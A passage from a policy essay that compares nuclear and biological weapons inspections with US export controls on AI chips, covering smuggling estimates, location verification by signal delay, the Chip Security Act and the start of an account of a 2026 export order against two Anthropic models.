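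| The same, in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the first two rows, a state could finish the parts before inspectors were due to notice anything. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic, since they assume the state has already built and tested every plant it needs, and they leave out the time for transport and final assembly. Even so, for the most dangerous materials, the detection goal is close to the point where detection would come too late to be useful.

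### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the treaty and let inspectors into its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, found it all there and reported nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending billions of dollars on secret enrichment, some of it in other buildings on the same site. One of its methods used giant electromagnets, which the United States had relied on in 1945 and then given up as inefficient, so few people were looking for them. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq rushed to make one bomb from the declared fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

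Inspectors discovered the enrichment programme after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere and a defector told them what to look for. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment.

Before the war, inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had done little to check whether it was complete. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must declare their uranium mines, their nuclear research and their manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit many more places at a day's notice and take samples, and a few specks of dust can reveal enrichment. More than 140 states have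 accepted the protocol. A state planning to cheat can decline it, though refusing attracts attention.

### After detection

Strikes and sanctions have had very different effects on nuclear programmes, and on what inspectors could see afterwards.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha that Iraq had not yet fuelled. Iraq lost its most direct route to plutonium. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concludes that the attack also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, using a slower and harder technical route. Ten years later that programme had brought Iraq close to a bomb. Inspectors still had access to Tuwaitha, but their inspections did not cover the weapons work. A strike does not always lead to a hidden programme. Syria did not rebuild the secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

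In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let them examine two waste sites and announced in 1993 that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and an attack risked a war too destructive for South Korea to accept. A deal that year froze the plutonium programme, with inspectors on site, but it broke down after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the treaty the next month, claiming that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until after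 North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. In the cheater's calculation, p was high and q was close to zero.

Iran has been both inspected and bombed. A 2015 deal capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67 percent and gave inspectors the access set out in the Additional Protocol. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying. That damaged any assurance that compliance would be rewarded. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

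Inspectors still knew a great deal about Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the country's stock on 13 June 2025 as 9,874.9 kg, of which 440.9 kg was enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this 60 percent material, which contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 in total, or more than ten significant quantities. Bombs normally use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and reaching that level from 60 percent takes little further work.

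On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-member board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks affected seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material, including the main enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the board in his IAEA statement (2025) that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have entered only the power station at Bushehr.

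Nobody outside Iran can therefore verify what has happened to the 440.9 kg. Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance. Iran has also declared a fourth enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency does not know its exact location. Arab News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* that in November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material.

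Formal punishment has been slow. The board waited more than a year after its finding to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. On 9 September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. Both can veto any Council measure, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October they voted against even putting the matter on the Council's agenda, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council was less divided and passed a series of sanctions. Those sanctions came back into force in 2025, so the Council would have had less left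 to threaten in a new resolution.

Iran now asks for an assurance before it will allow inspections. In a joint statement on 19 November 2026, Iran, China and Russia called for a complete end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *Tehran makes condemning the attacks a condition for resuming inspections*. Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said Iran has underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack, The Times of Israel reported in *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Such guarantees do not look likely soon. In early December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump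 said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

The strikes destroyed machinery that would take years to replace, and Iran has not tested a bomb. American and Israeli intelligence may know more than the inspectors do. But a truck can carry containers of enriched uranium, and the attacks ended the monitoring that would have shown whether anyone had moved it. Governments considering sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to weigh a similar loss of monitoring, since copied model weights would be even easier to move.

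### A ban without inspectors

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The convention did not set up an inspectorate. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted this arrangement partly because it had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969. Those weapons were unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons.

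The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, to develop germ weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed some 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built plants that could make anthrax by the tonne in wartime. The programme ran until at least 1992.

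An anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had been a visible sign of the programme. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Western experts argued for over a decade about whether to believe them. In the early 1990s, the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues got into the city and mapped where the victims had been on one particular day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. By then, the main evidence had come from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American visitors toured four of its sites in January 1991 and saw fermenters far larger than vaccine research needed, while their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, the same year Alibek defected.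 Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

A secret programme on this scale thus survived for about fifteen years until a senior insider left. Even inspectors with exceptional powers have struggled to uncover secret programmes. After 1991 UN teams could search Iraq almost at will, yet Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had made germs for weapons. The inspectors' best clue was that in the late 1980s Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, many times more than its hospitals could use.

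In 1995 negotiators began work on a verification system for the convention, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, let inspectors visit a random selection of them, and allowed any party to request an investigation of a suspected breach. The United States rejected the draft that July. Its officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence research. An American experiment gave the first of these arguments some support. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small plant in Nevada that could produce a harmless relative of anthrax, to see whether anyone would notice the purchases. The draft's defenders hoped that declarations and visits would make a programme as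 big as the Soviet one harder to hide, though they never claimed that visits would find everything. Without these measures, the chance of detection, p, remained close to what intelligence agencies could achieve alone.

### What each technology leaves visible

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of a material that hardly exists in nature. To make it, a state has to mine tonnes of ore and enrich the uranium in thousands of centrifuges, or build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. The material cannot multiply, so inspectors can measure it and expect to find the same amount a month later. Uranium enriched to 60 percent also has very few civilian uses, so it is suspicious wherever inspectors find it.

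A vial of anthrax can grow into a tonne in a few weeks, so germ-weapons inspectors could not use a threshold like the "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The same fermenters also make vaccines, and a crew can sterilise them before an inspector arrives. Often only the intention behind the work distinguishes a forbidden programme from a permitted one. Nuclear programmes are easier to detect, though inspectors have also missed hidden uranium plants, as in Iraq. This difference is only part of the reason the NPT has an inspectorate and the germ-weapons ban does not. The two superpowers also badly wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and neither cared as much about germ weapons.

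In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds the same pattern across a wider range of bans. They tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, when the incentives to do so are strong, or when many parties are involved. One of his examples is the American government's restriction on exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, which failed because the code was too easy to carry and copy.

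AI shares features with both nuclear and biological weapons. AI chips resemble enriched uranium because inspectors can count them and making them requires large, specialized facilities. Algorithms and model weights are more like germs because a single copy is enough to make more.

But the comparison of chips with uranium fails in two ways. First, a chip that trains a forbidden model looks the same as a chip that answers customers' questions, so chips are as ambiguous as fermenters. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee's answer to this problem was to forbid all plants outside an international authority. The same rule for large clusters of AI chips would put an enormous commercial industry under international control. Some articles of a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence are modelled on nuclear agreements.

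The other difference is that the dangerous quantity of chips keeps falling. Better bomb designs also need less plutonium, which is why the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted smaller significant quantities, but that change took decades. If the efficiency of AI software kept doubling every six months, the rate Eth and Davidson estimated, a model that took 100,000 chips to train would need 25,000 a year later and about 6,000 after two years, too few for analysts to find in satellite images. An embargo on chips therefore has to tighten its limits repeatedly, restricting more ordinary users each time. Otherwise, controlling AI gradually becomes more like controlling biological weapons than nuclear ones.

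### The record of restraint

The bans on nuclear and biological weapons are among the best known, but they may be a misleading sample of technology bans. Depending on how one counts, between 31 and 38 states have started or seriously considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave up. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also dropped plans to scatter radioactive dust as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built.

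Historians probably undercount cases of restraint. A weapon that a state builds leaves factories, victims and archives, whereas a rejected proposal may leave only a memo that is still secret. And once a technology has gone unbuilt for decades, people assume that it would never have worked, so they don't count the decision against it as restraint.

Other errors make bans look easier. Many successful bans concern things that hardly anyone wanted. Sandberg attributes the success of the ban on human cloning to low demand. States banned hostile weather modification in 1977, but the technique was unreliable and still has no serious military use. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors instead. Two popular older examples, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on overseas trade, were patchier than people usually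 assume, and there is little evidence that the printing ban was comprehensive. Several countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes, such as Sweden and South Korea, could also count to some degree on American protection as a substitute, and the nuclear powers still had their nuclear weapons when they gave up germ weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for major powers giving up weapons without a substitute.

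A ban that has held so far may still fail. Sandberg discusses Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows, unless research effectively stops. The conjecture sets no deadline, so it cannot be refuted by a ban's success to date, however long. For an embargo, it is more useful to ask how long restraint lasts, since even a few decades could be very valuable if people used them to prepare.

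The record is hard to apply to AI because few past cases involved similar incentives. A nuclear weapons programme typically costs money for a decade before it produces anything, and a single government can cancel it. AI companies sell a product at every step, and several of them are working in parallel. Sandberg expects bans to fail under these conditions. However, a ban on AI is more likely to succeed for as long as developing it requires large data centres.

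## American export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused to grant one. This is the largest working embargo in AI, and it depends on how well the US government can control the companies that make, sell and own the chips.

Nvidia and other American companies design most of these chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, with machines from ASML and memory from one of three suppliers. The United States regulates this production through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment, and a manufacturer that broke the rule could lose access to it. For these few companies, the loss from being caught, L in the cheater's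 calculation, is far larger than anything they could earn from a forbidden customer.

Export controls become harder to enforce once a chip leaves the factory. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. Because the factories are abroad, American officials also have fewer chances to notice and stop a diverted shipment.

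### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Its first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips. Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, but later allowed them again under licence.

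In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easier terms for close allies. The rule also covered model weights for the first time. Exporters would have needed a licence for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

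President Trump then loosened the controls on one fairly powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Bureau began to consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country. Buyers also had to screen their own customers.

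The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but the Chinese government let few of the chips in. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and its other licensed chips of the same generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chips.

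### The limit on rented computing

Chinese companies also used the chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in other countries and sending in their data to train models. The October 2023 rule had restricted exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not specify whether this covered renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

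The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, has been in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre will give companies from China, or from some twenty other countries under American arms embargoes, access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

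To find a chip's TPP, take the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

TechCrunch put the limit at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, which makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable. An H100 can do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same for both. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

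This is a low limit for training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. An operator cannot get round the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips would be of little use for training a large model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly, but they would work well for answering users' questions. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

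Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the operator won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the supplier knew about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after receiving its chips. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one or risk losing future supplies.

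The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The chip controls therefore restrict exports of the chips used to train powerful models, but not exports of the trained models. The US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models was a separate measure.

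### Smuggled chips

Smugglers can set up a company for one deal and then close it, whereas a data centre that breaks the new rule has an address and a business to lose. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, but a much larger share of China's chips. *Chip Smuggling* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, and potentially made up a third of China's computing capacity.

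These estimates start from the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, which together give a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, then use statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. If the known schemes added up to 100,000 chips, for example, the true total would be 200,000 if half of all smuggling were hidden and a million if nine tenths were. Nobody has a good way of measuring the hidden share, which is why the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom.

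Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". It told reporters that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). But court cases cover only the diversion that was caught, so the figure is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

Some of those cases are large. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reported that on 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China over $300 million worth of servers, with papers that listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations. In New York a broker pleaded guilty in a case involving $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers, and in August Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In an earlier case, more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million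 went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. At that price, about $37,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy some 67,000 chips, so a few schemes of that size could account for much of the estimated total.

The American nonprofit C4ADS has studied how restricted chips reach China. Some go to Chinese universities as part of larger equipment contracts, and others pass through Vietnam, India or Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The individual purchases and shipments that C4ADS documented on these two routes total only about $22 million. Larger sums go through companies whose real owners are hard to identify. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United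 States and Singapore are investigating for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had counted all of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

Technical data also suggest that banned chips may have reached China. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found monitoring data from 374 banned Nvidia Blackwell chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava warned that a relay could make a chip elsewhere seem to be in China, and that the data did not prove a violation. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that another group of researchers had found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest training on Blackwell chips. Even if the models were trained on Blackwell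 chips, the developers may have rented them abroad.

As in the Toshiba case, the penalties fall almost entirely on sellers rather than buyers. The Bureau finds smugglers through trade records, intelligence, industry tips and visits to foreign buyers. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Feldgoise thinks enforcement can break up large smuggling rings but could never stop smuggling completely.

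### Locating a chip by signal delay

An official who visits a data centre can count its chips, but the chips may leave after the visit. Signals allow more frequent checks. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the server measures how long the round trip took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, and the message has to go both ways. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

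300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, so over fibre the limit is about 1,000 km. The larger figure is the safer one, because radio links are faster than fibre and a smuggler might use them.

A fast response shows that the chip is close to the server, but a slow one shows very little about its location, since the signal may have taken an indirect route or waited in a queue. The method therefore works best far from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from China's Hainan island, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a response to a server there would have to arrive in under 1 millisecond to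 rule out China.

The server also has to know which chip is answering, so each chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that smugglers can route the messages through another computer. That would not help a smuggler whose chip is in China, because a relay in Singapore would still have to wait for the chip's answer. Copying the key is a more serious threat, because a computer in Singapore could then answer while the real chip worked in China. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to recognise each chip by small physical differences instead of a key. They re-identified up to 100 percent of chips, though only in small tests.

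Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with satellite positioning, video inspections, inventory software and other methods. They asked whether each method was accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether an outsider could verify the result. Only signal delay and physical inspections met all these criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. They recommend combining signal delay with a small number of inspections, but warn that signal delay has serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter.

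A system like this would mostly produce leads. If a chip sold to a Malaysian company stops responding, someone may have smuggled it, or it may be broken or switched off, and an inspector would have to check. Signal delay also can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A chip in Singapore that responds within 10 milliseconds could be training a model for a company in Beijing, which the November 2026 rule forbids.

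### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location check. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip exported. The mechanism could be software, hardware or regular audits at the buyer's site. Companies would have to report any chip whose location they could not confirm, and any sign of tampering.

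Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. It calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a buyer who had moved the chips might know when to bring them back. It also doubled the original 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms, and better ones might not be compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law. Shao (2026) criticises the bill's ambiguous wording and weak enforcement, and adds that it could harm the American chip industry.

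Other critics think it goes too far. Hoefer argues that honest companies would bear the costs while smugglers evaded the system, and that a record of where the world's AI chips are would attract hackers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into its customers' systems, which Nvidia denies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

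In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Two other bills were to be attached as well. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on chip-making machines, first through talks with allies and then, if necessary, by applying American rules to their companies. The final text had not been published, and neither chamber had voted on it.

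On 30 November, Nvidia said that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install Nvidia software that can track where chips are and supply that information for government audits. The plan weakens the claim, made earlier by an industry group to which Nvidia belongs, that chip tracking is untested and possibly infeasible. It also leaves much of the checking to a company that profits from selling more chips.

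### How far behind China is

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. The second gap was smaller partly because the American company Meta had released some of the best open models in those years. Both estimates predate the leading models of late 2026.

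A seven-month lag does not show whether the controls have worked. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese companies would be if they could buy every chip they wanted. They have also had smuggled and rented chips, and they can distil American models. Comparing the best models also leaves out how many copies each country can run. If AI systems take over AI research, a country with a nearly equal model and a tenth of the chips would have far fewer artificial researchers.

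Chinese companies act as though they are short of chips. They have paid smugglers and rented data centres abroad, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China". But the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models despite the controls, and they came much closer to the best American models than many people in Washington had expected.

Chinese production is growing from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the American controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has roughly four fifths of the peak computing speed of an H100, so if Huawei met its target, the year's output would match about 480,000 H100s, close to the number of chips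 that smugglers are thought to have brought into China over two years. China is still weak at lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, though its toolmakers have been gaining market share in other kinds of chip-making equipment, according to CSET's *Export Controls*.

Beijing kept the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong out of mainland China, even though they had more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make in 2026. According to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Apparently the Chinese government was willing to slow its AI companies down so that its chipmakers would have customers.

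### China's counter-embargo

China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and factory machines. In September 2025 the United States issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. On 9 October China announced new restrictions on rare earths. These copied the American foreign direct product rule and would have required Chinese licences even for some goods made in other countries that contained small amounts of Chinese material.

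After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended its October restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) reports. The rule targeted the use of subsidiaries to evade American export controls. The threat to cut off rare earths, which the United States could not quickly replace, gave China some bargaining power, but the chip controls stayed in force.

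In Sytsma's model, a follower could sometimes slow a leader by denying it supplies. The rare-earth dispute shows that a follower may well control a supply the leader needs. This bargaining power will shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, just as America's will shrink as China learns to make chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had promised countermeasures against the November 2026 rule as well, without naming any.

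### The case for the controls and against them

The case for the controls is that they limit China's supply of chips over the next few years. A modern chip factory takes years to build, and China cannot buy ASML's best machines. Even if a third of China's computing capacity is smuggled, its companies have far fewer chips than they would buy in an open market. If AI is about to speed up its own development, a shortage in the next few years matters much more than China's chip production in 2035. Supporters can also cite the effects of Washington's decision to relax the controls. Huang had lobbied for H200 sales, arguing that shutting American companies out of China helps their Chinese competitors. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the sales helped Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term and did not appear to change China's drive to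 make its own chips. If China will replace American chips anyway, the United States gains little except revenue by selling it more of them in the meantime.

Critics reply that the controls made that drive so urgent. *The Cairo Review* argues that they have cost Western chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked the restrictions on minerals and blocked the cooperation with China that AI safety requires. It also warns that they could make a war over Taiwan more likely, because Beijing might attack if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. The cost estimate looks high, since Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it cannot sell to China. Nvidia said in November that its backlog of orders was so long that the new rule would not reduce its revenue. The argument that the controls push China to replace American chips is stronger. Washington has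 never stated terms on which it would lift the controls, and within a year it banned the H20, allowed it again and then approved the H200. A Chinese company that relied on American chips could lose them at any time, whatever it did, so buying from Huawei is sensible even when Huawei's chips are worse. Once China can make enough good chips of its own, the United States will lose the bargaining power it gets from withholding American ones, which it may later want for negotiating an agreement on AI.

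Nobody can settle this dispute without knowing how quickly AI will advance. If the decisive years come before China can make enough chips, the controls will have succeeded even if they lead China to become self-sufficient sooner. If progress is slower, they may delay China by a few years but create a competitor that the United States can no longer influence.

The controls also concentrate power in Washington, and would do so even if they worked perfectly. In the five newly restricted countries, an American cloud company can import chips by filing reports, while a local competitor has to ask the American government for permission. Under the rule, those governments risk import restrictions and a lower status in the American export system if they tolerate evasion. Their citizens have no vote on these policies. The more the world's economy depends on AI, the more American decisions about chip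 licences affect other countries' growth.

Within Washington, the executive branch holds most of the power over these controls. The Bureau issued the November rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). According to the Bureau's press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. In the rule, the Bureau also asserts that many past rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, and it had asked Congress for a law to change this. The Bureau issued the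 rule before Congress had passed such a law.

Since January 2026 the administration has been able to approve or refuse each sale of H200s as it likes, and Trump could extend the same treatment to better chips. The bills attached to the defence bill would limit this discretion. While the AI Overwatch Act's ban lasted, he could not allow Blackwell sales to China in exchange for a trade concession. That would make American policy more predictable, including for China, but leave Washington with less to offer in a negotiation.

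## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that night. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. Unlike the chip controls, which make it harder for other countries to train powerful models, this order kept people from using models that already existed.

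### From the letter to the withdrawal

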